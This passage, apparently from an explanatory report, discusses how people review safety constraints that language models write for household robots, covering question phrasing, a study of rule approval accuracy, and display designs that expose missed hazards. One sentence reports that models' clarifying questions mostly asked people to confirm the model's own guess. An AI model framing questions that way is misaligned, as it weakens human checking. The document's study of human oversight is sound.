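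The robot should also phrase its question so that a careless "yes" keeps the protection. "Should I keep the coffee away from this laptop?" is safer than "Can I carry the coffee over this laptop?" If nobody answers, the constraint should stay. The software shouldn't leave the phrasing to the model, because the model may write questions that ask the person to confirm its existing guess about the cause of a problem. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, 97% of Qwen's questions and all of Cosmos-Reason2's did this when the robot couldn't find an object.

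### What people notice when they review constraints

An engineer could have the robot display its constraints for approval before it moves. There is little direct evidence on how well people check these constraints, particularly on how often they approve without checking and whether a map works better than a list. In the closest study, *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 adults the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a set of logical rules for one team's movements. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

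Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. They tended to approve the rules regardless of quality, so more often than not they were right when the rules guaranteed a win and wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Rules that allow a losing plan resemble a list with a missed constraint, because the robot can obey every rule and still do harm.

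Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they preferred the text. Their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. People familiar with formal logic did somewhat better overall, but they were very confident even when they were wrong. These mistakes matter because, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out, software applies a rule as written even if its author has misunderstood it.

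Household rules such as "no liquids above the laptop" are much easier to read than temporal logic, so the 45% figure doesn't predict how well people would review them. But participants earned money for each correct answer, and someone who just wants a cup of coffee moved has less reason to check carefully.

Another, simpler reason to expect reviewers to catch spurious constraints more easily than missed ones is that the spurious ones appear on the screen. A reviewer can read "no liquids above the plastic box", see that it's unnecessary and delete it. To find a missed constraint, they have to think of a hazard that isn't listed, which is the job they wanted the model to do. If they overlook a spurious constraint, they also get a second chance to notice it when the arm takes an odd detour.

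Human review can increase the share of constraints that are missing. In Brunke and colleagues' test, about 40% of GPT-4o's list was spurious even with separate prompts, so a reviewer would have good reason to delete many entries. If the reviewer also deleted 5% of the correct ones by mistake, the missing share would rise from 1% to about 6%. Adding the constraints GPT-4o missed could recover at most the original 1%. For serious hazards, it may be better to let reviewers add constraints freely but limit who can delete them and how long a deletion lasts, as with any other removal.

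A better display would make omissions visible. It could list every object near the planned path, including those without a rule, so that the reviewer sees "laptop: liquids allowed above". Brunke and colleagues' cluttered scene has 204 combinations, which is too many to list, but only a few lie on the mug's path. Siu and colleagues recommend testing two other aids in future. The first shows examples of behaviour that the rules allow, such as an animation of the mug passing over the keyboard. The second lets people choose between several sets of rules, which avoids a yes-or-no question that would encourage them to say yes.

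If the laptop is missing from the robot's map, it will also be missing from the list. Drawing the protected regions over the live camera image would help, because the reviewer could see a laptop on the desk with no region above it.
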